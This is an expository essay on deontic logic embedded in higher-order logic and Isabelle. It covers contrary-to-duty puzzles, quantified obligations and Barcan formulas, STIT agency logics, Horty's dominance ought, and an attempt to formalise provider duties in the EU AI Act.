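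Kjos-Hanssen verified the results of the 2026 paper in Lean, another proof assistant. He found the exam argument by studying the output of a script in the computer algebra system Maple. Jake Fennick took on implementing the earlier criticism in Isabelle as a master's project, according to Kjos-Hanssen's post *"A new approach to contrary-to-duty obligations" characterized*.

### Detachment with and without a ranking

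Carmo and Jones concluded that a theory of duties after a violation does not need a ranking of worlds. They conjectured that what is settled provides "the fundamental key to unravelling the tangled knot of CTD-problems", where CTD stands for contrary-to-duty. Prakken and Sergot's *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations* instead extended the ranking approach by adding a notion of necessity.

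A ranking with best worlds in every non-empty context satisfies (a) to (d) if ob(X) contains the propositions true at all the best worlds in X and nothing is obligatory in the empty context, but it need not satisfy (e). On the scores used earlier, Jones goes and tells at the best world overall, so telling is obligatory in W. If he stays at home, he can still tell, but telling is then worse than not telling, so the duty to tell should not carry over to that context.

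Kjos-Hanssen suggested two repairs, both based on a function that picks out the ideal worlds in each context. In the first, a proposition is obligatory if it is true at all the ideal worlds. This keeps (d) but weakens (e) to essentially the principle of system G, under which the standard of what is ideal stays the same in a narrower context only if that context still contains an ideal world. In the second, a proposition is obligatory only if it is true at all the ideal worlds of the context and at no others. This keeps (e) and blocks Ross's inference, but it fits Chisholm's first two sentences poorly. If "Jones goes" is obligatory, every world where he goes is ideal, including those where he arrives unannounced, so he cannot have a further duty to tell.

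The first repair works well with av and pv. At w₂, the best open world is w₂, so Jones has an actual obligation not to tell and no actual obligation to tell, while the ideal obligation to go remains. But factual detachment then needs a further restriction, because a duty conditional on φ may no longer apply if φ is settled but other settled facts rule out all the best φ-worlds.

One can keep the original form of factual detachment by making conditional obligation more demanding. Carmo and Jones's own truth condition for O(ψ/φ) requires ψ to be obligatory in every context within φ where ψ is possible. Benzmüller and colleagues could use the shorter clause because (e) makes the two clauses equivalent. Without (e), the longer clause guarantees that a conditional duty persists as more facts become settled, as long as one can fulfil it. Combined with a ranking, the longer clause makes all three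 of Chisholm's norms true if w₃ is best, followed by w₁, w₂ and w₀. But "Jones ought to go" then requires every world where he goes to be better than every world where he does not, so this norm is false if his neighbours would rather have no visit than a surprise one.

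## Quantifying over worlds, individuals and properties

The formulas so far use a single letter for "Jones goes", and no part of the formula refers to Jones himself. A rule such as "everyone ought to have a meal" is about people in general, so formalizing it requires variables for people and the quantifiers "every" and "some".

The deontic operators already quantify over worlds. O means "in every acceptable world" and P means "in some acceptable world". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the deontic square has an exact counterpart for the quantifiers of ordinary logic. The quantifier over worlds is hidden inside O, so an SDL formula cannot refer to a particular world. A quantifier over people is visible in the formula, and its position relative to O can change the formula's meaning.

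### Writing the worlds out

HOL has variables for worlds, so users can quantify over them explicitly, as they do when they state seriality. SDL can express seriality only indirectly, through axiom D, and it cannot express some other conditions at all. For example, the HOL formula ∀w. ¬(R w w) states that no world is acceptable relative to itself, but no SDL formula is valid for exactly the relations that meet this condition.

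Two standards can also be compared in HOL. Let L link each world to the legally acceptable worlds, and M to the morally acceptable ones. The condition ∀w v. (M w v ⟶ L w v) means that every morally acceptable world is legally acceptable, so whatever the law requires is also a moral duty.

Some formalisms outside HOL make the same choice. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) uses the situation calculus, a language for describing how actions change a situation. Oblg(φ, s) means that φ is true in all situations acceptable from s. Because s appears in the formula, one can compare what is obligatory before and after someone makes a promise.

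### One definition for every type

A predicate such as h, "helps", has type *e* ⇒ σ. It takes a person and returns a proposition, so h Ann is the proposition that Ann helps, and h Ann w is a truth value. The lifted quantifiers are

∀xφ(x) = λw. ∀x. φ x w

∃xφ(x) = λw. ∃x. φ x w.

The formula ∀x h(x) is true at a world w if h x w is true for every x. The quantifier in the formula belongs to the deontic logic, and the one in its truth condition belongs to HOL.

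HOL reads ∀xφ(x) as a function ∀ applied to the predicate λx. φ(x). All binding of variables therefore goes through λ, and the embedding needs no rules of its own for it. Benzmüller and Paulson (2009), in *Quantified Multimodal Logics in Simple Type Theory*, defined one such function for individuals and another for propositions. Isabelle needs only one definition, because it has variables for types. The lifted ∀ has type (α ⇒ σ) ⇒ σ, where α can be any type:

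| α | The quantifier ranges over | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *e* | Individuals | Everyone helps |
| *e* ⇒ σ | Properties | Ann has every property that Ben has |
| σ | Propositions | Everything obligatory is the case |
| *i* | Worlds | φ is true at every world |

*Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) adds quantifiers to Carmo and Jones's logic with two short definitions of this kind.

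Quantifying over worlds inside the deontic logic requires a way to refer to them. Benzmüller and Paulson define @ᵥφ as λw. φ v, which means "φ is true at v". If we also write acc(v) for λw. R w v, "v is acceptable", then Oφ is the same proposition as

∀v(acc(v) → @ᵥφ).

At w, both unfold to ∀v. (R w v ⟶ φ v).

### Someone ought to help

Suppose a neighbour needs help and only Ann and Ben are around. Only Ann helps at world i₁, and only Ben helps at world i₂. Both worlds are acceptable from i₁ and from i₂.

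- O∃xh(x) is true, because someone helps at each acceptable world.
- ∃xOh(x) is false, because neither Ann nor Ben helps at both.

So someone ought to help, but there is nobody in particular who ought to. Many duties are like this. For example, you may have a duty to give to some charity without there being any charity to which you ought to give. In HOL the difference is just the order of two quantifiers:

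O∃xh(x) at w: ∀v. (R w v ⟶ ∃x. h x v)

∃xOh(x) at w: ∃x. ∀v. (R w v ⟶ h x v)

The inference from ∃xOh(x) to O∃xh(x) is valid, because if a particular person helps at every acceptable world, then someone helps at each of those worlds.

In the same model, ∀xP¬h(x) is true because Ann may refrain from helping and so may Ben. But P∀x¬h(x) is false because they are not permitted to both refrain.

### The Barcan formulas

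With "every" in place of "some", the order makes no difference. The two halves of the equivalence take their names from the logician Ruth Barcan Marcus:

- Barcan formula: ∀xOφ(x) → O∀xφ(x)
- Converse Barcan formula: O∀xφ(x) → ∀xOφ(x)

To prove the Barcan formula, suppose that ∀xOφ(x) is true at w.

1. Then ∀x. ∀v. (R w v ⟶ φ x v).
2. Let v be any world acceptable from w, and x any individual. By line 1, φ x v.
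3. Since x was arbitrary, ∀x. φ x v.
4. Since v was arbitrary, ∀v. (R w v ⟶ ∀x. φ x v), so O∀xφ(x) is true at w.

The converse starts from line 4. Given any x and any acceptable v, everything satisfies φ at v, so φ x v holds. Neither proof assumes anything about R, but both assume that x ranges over the same individuals at every world, because HOL's ∀x always ranges over everything of type *e*.

Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026), in *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL*, had Isabelle prove both formulas automatically, in embeddings whose faithfulness they also checked by machine. They proved too that "possibly someone" and "someone possibly" are equivalent, and described this as a collapse of the distinction between the two scopes. The collapse does not extend to O and "some", as Ann and Ben show:

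| Formulas | Relation when all worlds share one domain |
|---|---|
| ∀xOφ(x) and O∀xφ(x) | Equivalent |
| ∃xPφ(x) and P∃xφ(x) | Equivalent |
| ∀xFφ(x) and F∃xφ(x) | Equivalent |
| ∃xOφ(x) and O∃xφ(x) | Only ∃xOφ(x) implies O∃xφ(x) |
| ∀xPφ(x) and P∀xφ(x) | Only P∀xφ(x) implies ∀xPφ(x) |

Conditional operators also have Barcan formulas, as long as the condition does not contain x. *Quantified Conditional Logics are Fragments of HOL* (2012) reports that two provers, LEO-II and Satallax, each took 0.01 seconds to prove the Barcan formula for a general conditional operator and another 0.01 seconds to prove its converse. Both formulas also hold for Åqvist's O(ψ/φ), because it too means that ψ is true at all worlds of a certain kind.

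A shared domain does not guarantee the Barcan formula under every definition of obligation. Suppose that Ann and Ben both need a hospital's only ventilator, and that Ann gets it at world i₁ and Ben at world i₂. Carmo and Jones's conditions allow {i₁} and {i₂} to be obligatory in the context {i₁, i₂}. Each patient then ought to get the ventilator, but it is not obligatory that both get it, since that is impossible. The Barcan formula therefore fails in Carmo and Jones's logic, to which Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added quantifiers. The converse still holds there, by Ross's inference.

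Lewis's rule gives a subtler failure. If you are late with the borrowed car, then for every length of time after noon, however short, the rule gives you a duty to return the car within that time, but it gives you no duty to return it within all of these times. Any two of these duties combine into one, but infinitely many do not. *Semantical Investigations on Non-classical Logics with Recovery Operators* (2021) notes that, in general, the Barcan formula needs assumptions "of an infinitary character" but its converse does not.

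### People who exist at only some worlds

The lifted ∀ ranges over everyone of type *e*, including people who might have existed but do not. To restrict it, one adds a constant E of type *e* ⇒ σ, where E x w means that x exists at w, and defines

∀ᴱxφ(x) = λw. ∀x. (E x w ⟶ φ x w).

Benzmüller and colleagues include both versions in their embedding and call the restricted quantifier "actualist" and the unrestricted one "possibilist".

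Let m(x) be "x has a meal". In the following model, i₂ is the only world acceptable from either world:

| World | Who exists? | Who has a meal? |
|---|---|---|
| i₁ | Ann | Ann |
| i₂ | Ann and Ben | Ann |

Ann is the only person who exists at i₁, and she has a meal at i₂. So at i₁ everyone who exists ought to have a meal, and ∀ᴱxOm(x) is true. But it is not obligatory that everyone have a meal, because Ben exists at i₂ and has no meal there. O∀ᴱxm(x) is therefore false, and the Barcan formula fails.

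Rewriting both norms with the unrestricted quantifier shows where they differ:

- ∀ᴱxOm(x) is ∀x(E(x) → Om(x)).
- O∀ᴱxm(x) is O∀x(E(x) → m(x)), which is equivalent to ∀xO(E(x) → m(x)) by the unrestricted Barcan formulas.

The condition "x exists" is outside O in one norm and inside it in the other, like the conditions in the narrow-scope and wide-scope renderings of Chisholm's puzzle. The norm covers only people who exist now if the condition is outside, and whoever exists at the acceptable worlds if it is inside. A law that entitles every child to schooling normally has the wider coverage, since it applies to children born after it was passed.

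The converse Barcan formula fails if someone who exists here does not exist at an acceptable world. Suppose instead that Ann and Ben both exist at i₁ but only Ann exists at i₂, where she has a meal and Ben does not. Then O∀ᴱxm(x) is true at i₁, though Om(Ben) is false. *Nested Sequents for Quantified Modal Logics* (2023) states that the Barcan formula is valid if domains can only shrink, so that everyone who exists at an acceptable world also exists here, and that the converse is valid if domains can only grow.

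Deontic logicians have a reason to avoid the converse Barcan formula. Everyone who exists at a world exists there, so O∀ᴱxE(x) is valid. The formula then gives ∀ᴱxOE(x), which means that everyone who exists ought to exist. But if a couple breaks a promise to remain childless by having a child, perhaps that child does not exist at any acceptable world.

### Names and descriptions

A constant of type *e*, such as Jose, denotes the same person at every world. Philosophers call such a term rigid. If two rigid terms denote the same person, we can replace one with the other anywhere, even inside O.

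"The Pope" denotes different people at different worlds, so its type is *i* ⇒ *e*. Let b(x) be "x blesses Marie". Then "the Pope ought to bless Marie" has two readings:

- Descriptive: λw. ∀v. (R w v ⟶ b (pope v) v). At each acceptable world, whoever is Pope there blesses her.
- Referential: λw. ∀v. (R w v ⟶ b (pope w) v). The person who is Pope here blesses her at each acceptable world.

Parent and Pichler argue in *Extensionality vs Intensionality* that duties normally call for the referential reading. If the Pope ought to bless Marie, and Jose is the Pope, then Jose ought to bless her. This inference is valid on the referential reading because pope w is Jose. Parent and Pichler follow Castañeda, who held that a person's obligations do not depend on how that person is described.

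On the descriptive reading, replacing a term with another for the same individual can lead from a true sentence to a false one. In an example that Parent and Pichler credit to Paul McNamara, Jose is the Pope, but he rigged the election and Joey got the most votes, so Joey ought to be the Pope. If we replace "the Pope" with "Jose", we get the absurd conclusion that Joey ought to be Jose. The same can happen with two descriptions. Jose is both the Pope and the man who rigged the election, but it does not follow that Joey ought to be the man who rigged the election.

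Because the election was rigged, it also ought to be that the Pope is not Pope. Only the referential reading can express this duty. The descriptive reading requires someone to be Pope and not Pope at the same acceptable world, whereas the referential reading means that Jose is not Pope at any acceptable world. If there is exactly one Pope, the referential reading is equivalent to ∃x(Pope(x) ∧ O¬Pope(x)).

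Lou Goble showed that free replacement under O, together with the usual laws, makes every truth obligatory. Parent and Pichler give a variant of his argument. Let r be "someone has robbed Smith", and suppose that Jones exists at every world.

1. r, since someone has robbed Smith.
2. Jones is the x such that x is Jones and r. (This odd description denotes Jones if r is true, and nobody otherwise.)
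3. O(Jones exists), since he exists at every world.
4. O(the x such that x is Jones and r exists), by replacement from lines 2 and 3.
5. Or, by RM, because that x exists only if r is true.

Any truth can take the place of r. Given D, everything obligatory is also true, because if φ were obligatory but false, ¬φ would be obligatory too, which D rules out. Something would then be obligatory if and only if it is true.

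Writing the worlds out in HOL shows that the argument mixes the two readings. On the descriptive reading, line 4 does not follow, because the description denotes nobody at an acceptable world without a robbery. On the referential reading, line 4 means only that Jones exists at the acceptable worlds, so line 5 does not follow from it. Parent and Pichler adopt Goble's solution, which keeps replacement and restricts RM to entailments that remain valid when variables replace all their names and descriptions. This rules out the step to line 5, because the entailment behind it does not remain valid under that replacement.

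Parent and Pichler carry this out for system F, where they evaluate each formula at one world from the standpoint of another, which determines what the terms denote. They also prove that freely replacing terms that denote the same thing under □ leads to the same collapse, so their logic has a second necessity operator that does not allow such replacement. For example, the number of planets is eight, and eight is necessarily eight, but the number of planets is not necessarily eight. Åqvist's axiom Abs, by which conditional duties hold at every world or at none, fails for this second operator because a duty of "the Pope" may belong to different people at different worlds. They leave finding a complete set of axioms to future work.

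A world may also have no Pope, or two. HOL's functions always return a value, so pope w must be someone even then. *Labelled calculi for quantified modal logics with definite descriptions* (2020) lists several conventions, such as letting all empty descriptions denote one chosen object, or letting each denote something that does not exist. Parent and Pichler use an extra object that belongs to no world's domain. Bertrand Russell's alternative replaces "the Pope blesses Marie" with "exactly one person is Pope, and that person blesses Marie". The two readings then differ in whether O stands before or after "exactly one person".

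Variables inside O also help answer Peter Geach's 1981 objection to analysing "we ought to pay" as "it ought to be the case that we pay". Lokhorst (1999), in *Geach's Deontic Quantifier*, replies that a quantified deontic logic can represent Geach's own proposal if it has an operator that forms predicates. In HOL, that operator is λ. If pays(x) means that x pays, then λx. O(pays(x)) is the property of being someone who ought to pay.

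### Properties and propositions

An SDL theorem with the letter φ holds for every proposition φ, so SDL has a way to make claims about all propositions. It has no way to claim that some proposition or other has a certain status. With a quantifier over propositions, "some duty is violated" becomes

∃p(Op ∧ ¬p).

The argument that linked Oφ → φ to reflexivity also shows that this formula is true at w exactly when w is not acceptable from itself. The formula is therefore valid exactly when no world is acceptable from itself, the condition that SDL could not express.

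The Barcan formulas also hold for quantifiers over propositions. So ∀pO(Op → p), which means that each duty ought to be fulfilled, is equivalent to O∀p(Op → p), which means that it ought to be the case that all duties are fulfilled.

Quantifying over propositions raises the question of when two of them are the same. Benzmüller and colleagues tested lifted versions of the main axioms of Church's type theory and proved all but one, the principle that propositions with the same truth value are identical. They used Nitpick to refute it with two propositions that agree at one world and differ at another. If the principle held, obligation would be a truth function.

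One moral principle that needs a quantifier over properties is that people who are alike in all morally relevant respects have the same duties. For the duty to help, it reads

∀x∀y(∀Q(Rel(Q) → (Q(x) ↔ Q(y))) → (Oh(x) ↔ Oh(y))),

where Q ranges over properties and Rel(Q) means that Q is morally relevant. If Ann and Ben are alike in these respects, either both of them ought to help or neither has an individual duty to. Given an agreed list of relevant properties, first-order logic could name them one by one. But people who disagree about the list can still accept the principle, and then only a variable will do.

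Without Rel, the principle would be trivial. The quantifier ranges over every property that a λ-expression can define, including λz. (z = Ann), the property of being Ann. Only Ann has it, so nobody else is like her in all respects, and the principle would imply only that Ann has the same duties as herself.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller use such quantifiers to formalise the ethics of Alan Gewirth, who tried to derive rights from what it is to act for a purpose. They treat a purpose as a proposition that someone wants to make true. One of their axioms is

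∀p∀Q∀x(Good(x, p) ∧ Needs(x, Q, p) → Good(x, Q(x))).

If p is good in x's eyes, and x needs property Q to achieve p, then x's having Q is also good in x's eyes. The definition of a right has the same style. A person x has a right to Q if it ought to be that nobody interferes with x's having Q. Since Q is a variable, the definition covers a right to any property.

Another of their axioms makes freedom and well-being necessary for every purpose. "Every" includes purposes that Gewirth's readers may not have in mind, such as losing one's freedom. Together the two axioms imply that someone who values losing their freedom must also regard having it as good. Anyone who uses the formula is committed to this claim, whether or not they noticed it. A defender of Gewirth can accept it, since even someone who sets out to give up their freedom needs that freedom to act.

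## Obligations of particular agents

If you must return a friend's car by noon, then your friend ought to have the car at noon. In SDL the second claim becomes Oh(friend), where h(x) means "x has the car at noon". This formula refers to your friend but not to you, even though the duty is yours. Philosophers therefore distinguish an impersonal "ought" ("it ought to be that φ") from a personal one ("a ought to bring it about that φ").

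### Three ways to add an agent

Let a and b be agents, of type *e*.

| Approach | Formula | Types in HOL |
|---|---|---|
| Give each agent an obligation operator | Oᵃφ | O: *e* ⇒ (σ ⇒ σ) |
| Apply an impersonal O to an agency operator | O[a]φ | O: σ ⇒ σ, and [ ]: *e* ⇒ (σ ⇒ σ) |
| Name the bearer and the person who is owed | Oᵃᵇφ | O: *e* ⇒ (*e* ⇒ (σ ⇒ σ)) |

(The raised letter is unrelated to Carmo and Jones's Oₐ, which stands for actual obligation.)

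In the first approach the accessibility relation takes an agent as an extra argument, and the definition becomes

Oᵃφ = λw. ∀v. (R a w v ⟶ φ v).

Different agents can then have opposite duties. A defence lawyer's duty to win an acquittal is consistent with the prosecutor's duty to win a conviction, even though axiom D holds for each lawyer separately. The operator does not require the bearer of a duty to do anything. Your duty that your friend have the car back is fulfilled even if your sister returns it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul McNamara considers duties of this kind more basic than duties to act. You may, for example, be obligated to be at home at noon. A duty to do something is then a duty to be someone who does it.

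The second approach goes back to Alexius Meinong and Roderick Chisholm. Read [a]φ as "a sees to it that φ". Your duty to return the car is then the impersonal duty O[you]h(friend). This notation separates claims that are easy to confuse. Suppose Jane is near a candle, and let l be "the candle is lit":

- O¬[Jane]l: Jane ought not to light the candle.
- O[Jane]¬l: Jane ought to see to it that the candle stays unlit, for instance by locking it away from everyone else.
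- ¬O[Jane]l: Jane has no duty to light the candle.

At each world, Jane sees to it that the candle is lit, sees to it that it is not lit, or does neither. At least one of these three kinds of world must be acceptable, so there are 2³ − 1 = 7 possible combinations of acceptable kinds. Deontic logicians call these combinations Jane's normative positions. In one position she must light the candle, and in another she may do any of the three.

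The third approach gives each pair of agents its own accessibility relation, so it can express that you owe the car to your friend and not to your friend's neighbour. Your friend's claim against you needs no further operator, because it is the same relation described from your friend's side. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld made this correspondence famous in 1913.

Directed duties also allow a new treatment of the two promises, to Jones that you would meet him and to Smith that you would not. You owe it to Jones to meet him, and you owe it to Smith not to meet Jones. These duties involve different relations, so both can hold without making everything obligatory. But neither relation settles what you ought to do in the end. Defining Oᵃφ as "a owes φ to someone", ∃xOᵃˣφ, would bring back the conflict and leave out duties that we owe to nobody in particular, such as, perhaps, a duty not to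 destroy a beautiful landscape.

### Seeing to it that

The best-known logics of agency are the STIT logics, named after the phrase "seeing to it that". Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced them in the late 1980s. In these logics, a world is a whole course of events, and several worlds can share the same present moment. An agent's options at that moment divide these worlds into cells. By choosing an option, the agent excludes all the worlds outside that option's cell. Other people and chance determine which world within the cell becomes actual.

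Let M w v mean that w and v belong to the same moment, and C a w v that they also belong to the same cell of agent a. Then

[a]φ = λw. ∀v. (C a w v ⟶ φ v)

□φ = λw. ∀v. (M w v ⟶ φ v).

An agent a sees to it that φ if a's choice guarantees φ, and φ is settled if it is true whatever anyone chooses. The definitions of [a] and Oᵃ have the same form, but C and R obey different conditions. Every world belongs to its own cell, so [a]φ implies φ, but Oᵃφ does not, because an agent can fail to do what is required.

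On this definition, everybody sees to it that 2 + 2 = 4. The "deliberative" version, [a]φ ∧ ◇¬φ, avoids this by also requiring that φ could have been false. Carmo and Jones used a similar requirement to exclude duties that nobody can violate.

STIT logics also assume that agents choose independently, so that no one's choice can remove an option from anyone else. With two agents, every cell of one must overlap every cell of the other at the same moment. HOL can state the condition for any number of agents in one formula:

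∀f. ((∀a b. M (f a) (f b)) ⟶ ∃w. ∀a. C a (f a) w).

The variable f has type *e* ⇒ *i*. It assigns each agent a world, and thereby an option. The formula requires that some world belong to all of these options.

Suppose a fallen tree blocks a neighbour's door. Ann (a) and Ben (b) can move it if they both push, but anyone who pushes alone only hurts their back.

| World | Does Ann push? | Does Ben push? | Does the tree move? | Score |
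|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| w₂ | Yes | No | No | 0 |
| w₃ | No | Yes | No | 0 |
| w₄ | No | No | No | 1 |

Ann's cells are {w₁, w₂} and {w₃, w₄}, and Ben's are {w₁, w₃} and {w₂, w₄}. Each of Ann's cells overlaps each of Ben's, so their choices are independent. Let p be "Ann pushes" and m "the tree moves". At w₁:

1. [a]p is true, because Ann pushes at both worlds in her cell.
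2. [a]m is false, because the tree does not move at w₂.
3. [b]m is false, because the tree does not move at w₃.
4. [a, b]m is true, because w₁ is the only world that lies in both their cells.

Ann and Ben together see to it that the tree moves, though neither does so alone.

Independence has a surprising consequence for duties to make other people act:

1. Suppose [a][b]φ is true at w, and let v be any world at the same moment.
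2. By independence, some world u lies in a's cell at w and also in b's cell at v.
3. [b]φ is true at u, because u is in a's cell at w.
4. φ is true at v, because u and v are in the same cell of b.

An agent a can see to it that b sees to it that φ only if φ is already settled. Yet parents, employers and legislators often impose duties to see to it that someone else does something. To make sense of these duties, the logic must represent time, so that one agent can act first and limit what the other can do later.

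### Everyone, someone and the group

Here O means truth at the best worlds, as in the ranking approach. In the tree case, only w₁ is best. In a second case, one person is enough. Somebody has to call an ambulance, and it makes no difference whether Ann calls, Ben calls or both do. The four worlds are as before, with "calls" in place of "pushes", and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are equally good. In the table, φ stands for the result (the tree moves, or someone calls), and d(x) means that x pushes or calls.

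| Claim | Formula | Tree | Ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone ought to do it | ∀xO[x]d(x) | True | False |
| Someone in particular ought to bring about the result | ∃xO[x]φ | False | False |
| It ought to be that someone brings about the result | O∃x[x]φ | False | True |
| It ought to be that the group brings about the result | O[a, b]φ | True | True |

In the lower three rows, each formula implies the next. In both cases, the group has a duty that no member has, but for different reasons. Neither Ann nor Ben can move the tree alone, so neither could have a duty to do so. Each of them could call the ambulance, but nothing determines which of them has to. If nobody calls, on this analysis the group has failed in its duty, but no individual has failed in theirs.

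A group is a set of agents, so in HOL its type is *e* ⇒ *bool*, and the group operator takes such a set G as its first argument:

[G]φ = λw. ∀v. (M w v ∧ (∀x. (G x ⟶ C x w v)) ⟶ φ v).

One can therefore quantify over groups as well, and write, for instance, that some group or other ought to clear the road.

### Horty's objection

So far an agent's duty has been an impersonal "ought" about what the agent does. Horty (2001), in *Agency and deontic logic*, argues that this is a mistake. In his best-known example, an agent with $5 can either keep it or gamble it and end up with $10 or nothing. More money is better, so in the best world the agent gambles and wins. With g for "the agent gambles", O[a]g is therefore true. But the agent has no reason in this example to gamble, because the agent cannot choose to win.

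Horty instead compares options, by analogy with decisions under uncertainty. One option is at least as good as another if, whatever the other agents do, none of its outcomes is worse than any outcome of the other. It dominates the other if it is at least as good as the other but the other is not at least as good as it. If the agent has finitely many options, the agent ought to see to it that φ when φ is true throughout every undominated option. If gambling yields $10 or nothing and not gambling yields $5, neither option dominates, so the agent has no duty to gamble and no duty to refrain.

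This has the same formal structure as the first approach, but R a w v now means that v belongs to one of a's undominated options. Each agent's relation therefore comes from the agent's options and the ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the basic laws hardly change, since the new operator still obeys K and D.

The verdict on Ann and Ben does change. If Ben pushes, Ann does better to push (3 against 0). If he does not, she does better to stand back (1 against 0). Neither option dominates, so she has no duty to push, and by the same reasoning neither does Ben. Together they have four joint options, and pushing together dominates the other three. So the group ought to move the tree, though neither member has a duty to push. This is sensible advice for Ann if she cannot tell what Ben will do, but it is less satisfactory as a verdict afterwards, because if both stand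 by, the group has violated its duty and neither of them has done anything wrong. The result also depends on pushing alone being worse than neither pushing. If w₂ and w₃ were no worse than w₄, pushing would dominate, and both would have a duty to push.

Critics have asked whether the gambling case refutes the Meinong–Chisholm analysis or only its combination with one definition of O. The conclusion O[a]g depends on the rule that whatever is true at the best worlds is obligatory. Sven Danielsson argued in 2002 that very similar problems arise where no agency is involved.

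Horty's rule also doesn't depend on how likely the agent is to win. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) adds the agent's beliefs. If people ought to choose the option with the highest expected value, then an agent who puts the chance of winning at 60% expects $6 from gambling and ought to gamble, while one who puts it at 40% ought not to.

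### STIT logic in Isabelle

*A Deontic Logic Reasoning Infrastructure* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2018) lists the deontic logics that researchers had encoded in HOL. The list includes no STIT logic, although the paper mentions Horty's as a proposed starting point for ethical agency. *Deontic Agency and Moral Luck* (Meder, 2018) encodes a STIT logic with operators for past and future and combines it with an input/output logic, which supplies the obligations. Its test cases, including one about drunk drivers, concern moral luck, where people are held responsible for things beyond their control.

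In a master's thesis at the University of Bamberg, Lara Lawniczak encoded a STIT logic with its own obligation operator, which Kees van Berkel and Tim Lyon had published in 2019. Like Horty's logic, it uses Oᵃ, but it only requires the acceptable worlds to make up one or more complete cells of the agent, instead of computing them from a ranking. So if a world where you gamble and win is acceptable, the one where you gamble and lose is too.

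This requirement yields a stronger version of "ought implies can" than Kanger's reduction, which requires only that whatever is obligatory be possible. If Oᵃφ is true, then φ is true throughout at least one of a's cells, so a has an option that guarantees φ. Ann therefore cannot have a duty to move the tree, even though it is possible that the tree moves. Philosophers disagree about what "can" should mean. *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon 2026) provides a family of STIT logics for the different readings.

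Lawniczak (2025), in *Towards Automated Ethical Reasoning*, reports that Sledgehammer proved most of the logic's axioms, including "ought implies can", but that Nitpick found no model. Lawniczak correctly suspected that the logic has only infinite models. Every world has another in its future, a world in the future of a future world is also in the original world's future, and no world is in its own future. In a finite model, a chain of ever later worlds would have to return to an earlier one, which would then be in its own future. Nitpick searches only finite models, so it cannot show that the axioms are consistent or find counterexamples to false claims. When Lawniczak allowed a world to be in its own future, Nitpick found a model with one world, but it also found counterexamples to four principles of the logic. Meder's encoding had a similar problem.

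The Isabelle file also departs from the original logic in two places. Its □ ranges over all worlds, including those at other moments. Its axiom for independence is

∀w₁ w₂. (M w₁ w₂ ⟶ ∃w. ∀a. C a w₁ w),

which uses the same world w₁ for every agent where the correct condition has f a. Taking w to be w₁ always satisfies it, so the axiom adds nothing. This probably explains why Sledgehammer could not prove the logic's principle of independence.

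### The EU AI Act

Lawniczak aimed to represent the European Union's AI Act, using the 2021 draft, and found duties of particular agents in every part of the Act that the thesis covers. For example, providers of high-risk AI systems must have a quality management system, and importers must check that providers have carried out an assessment. Because the STIT logic had no finite models, Lawniczak extended Carmo and Jones's logic in two ways.

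The first extension gives each role its own copies of av, pv and ob. A constant d stands for "the provider", and ob_d contains the provider's duties. The second extension makes the agent an argument, so that ob has the type *e* ⇒ (σ ⇒ (σ ⇒ *bool*)), and expresses roles by predicates. Only the second can express a rule such as

∀x∀y(HighRisk(x) ∧ ProviderOf(y, x) → Oʸ(y sees to it that x complies)).

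The first applies a duty of "the provider" to all providers alike. It also treats different roles as different agents, but under the Act an importer can count as a provider.

Both extensions have only one axiom for "sees to it that", namely that whatever an agent sees to is the case. This is enough for the rule about importers, because it follows that if the importer sees to it that the provider sees to it that an assessment takes place, then the assessment takes place. In a full STIT logic without time, the importer could see to it that the provider does this only if the assessment were already settled. But it does not even follow from the axiom that an agent who sees to it that φ and ψ also sees to it that φ.

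| | One copy per role | Agent as argument |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model of the bare logic that Nitpick found | Two worlds | One world |
| Article 16: must the provider report a system that does not comply? | Proved | Proved |
| Article 16: must the provider not report it? | Refuted | Neither proved nor refuted |
| Article 32: five conclusions about four kinds of agent | All proved | All proved |

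Article 16 contains a contrary-to-duty obligation: the provider must make the system comply, and must inform the authorities if it does not. With the agent as an argument, Nitpick ran out of time searching for a model of these rules. The recorded search allowed only one world, and the rules have no one-world model. Under condition (a), nothing impossible is obligatory, so everything obligatory is true in a one-world model, and a duty can be violated only if there are at least two worlds. Lawniczak suspected instead that the models were too complex.

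Nitpick reported no two-world model of the bare logic, but one is easy to construct from the two-world model of Carmo and Jones's original logic. Every agent gets the same av, pv and ob as in that model, and no agent ever sees to anything. The axioms are therefore consistent with two worlds, and Nitpick's search missed the model.

The successful result for Article 16 is also weaker than it looks. In the model that Nitpick found with one copy per role, every proposition true at some world is obligatory for the provider, so the provider ought to inform the authorities and also ought not to. The model shows that the rules are consistent, but only by giving the provider conflicting duties. Nitpick needed a different model to show that the duty not to inform the authorities does not follow.

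Formalising other parts of the Act requires more than agents and duties. Some rules depend on beliefs, because they apply when a provider "has reason to consider" that a system does not comply, and others set deadlines. Lawniczak left beliefs and time for later work. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak and Benzmüller, 2025) analyses the kinds of operator that the Act requires, as preparation for formalising it.

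Lawniczak suggests trying a ranking of worlds instead of ob to represent the duties themselves. In HOL, the ranking could have type *e* ⇒ (*i* ⇒ (*i* ⇒ *bool*)), with an agent as its first argument. If each agent's duties follow system E, the ranking needs no axioms, which should make it much easier for Nitpick to find models.

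## Whether the encoding matches the logic

Isabelle checks that a conclusion follows from definitions in HOL. It cannot check that the definitions describe the intended deontic logic, and mistakes are easy to make. In Lawniczak's encoding of a STIT logic, the axiom for independent choices adds nothing, so Isabelle could not prove a principle of the logic. An early encoding of input/output logic was too strong, and provers derived duties from it that do not follow in the logic.

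### An encoding that proved too much

In input/output logic, a norm is a pair (a, x), where a is a condition and x is what the norm requires under that condition. The pair is not a sentence, so it is neither true nor false at any world. The simplest version of the logic, called out₁, derives the duties in a given situation in three steps:

1. Take everything that follows logically from the description of the situation.
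2. For each norm whose condition is among these consequences, collect what the norm requires.
3. Take everything that follows from the collected requirements.

Suppose the norm (a, e) requires evacuating the building if there is a fire, and (b, e) requires evacuating it if there is a flood. You know only that there is a fire or a flood, a ∨ b. Neither a nor b follows from this, so neither norm applies at step 2, and out₁ yields no duty to evacuate.

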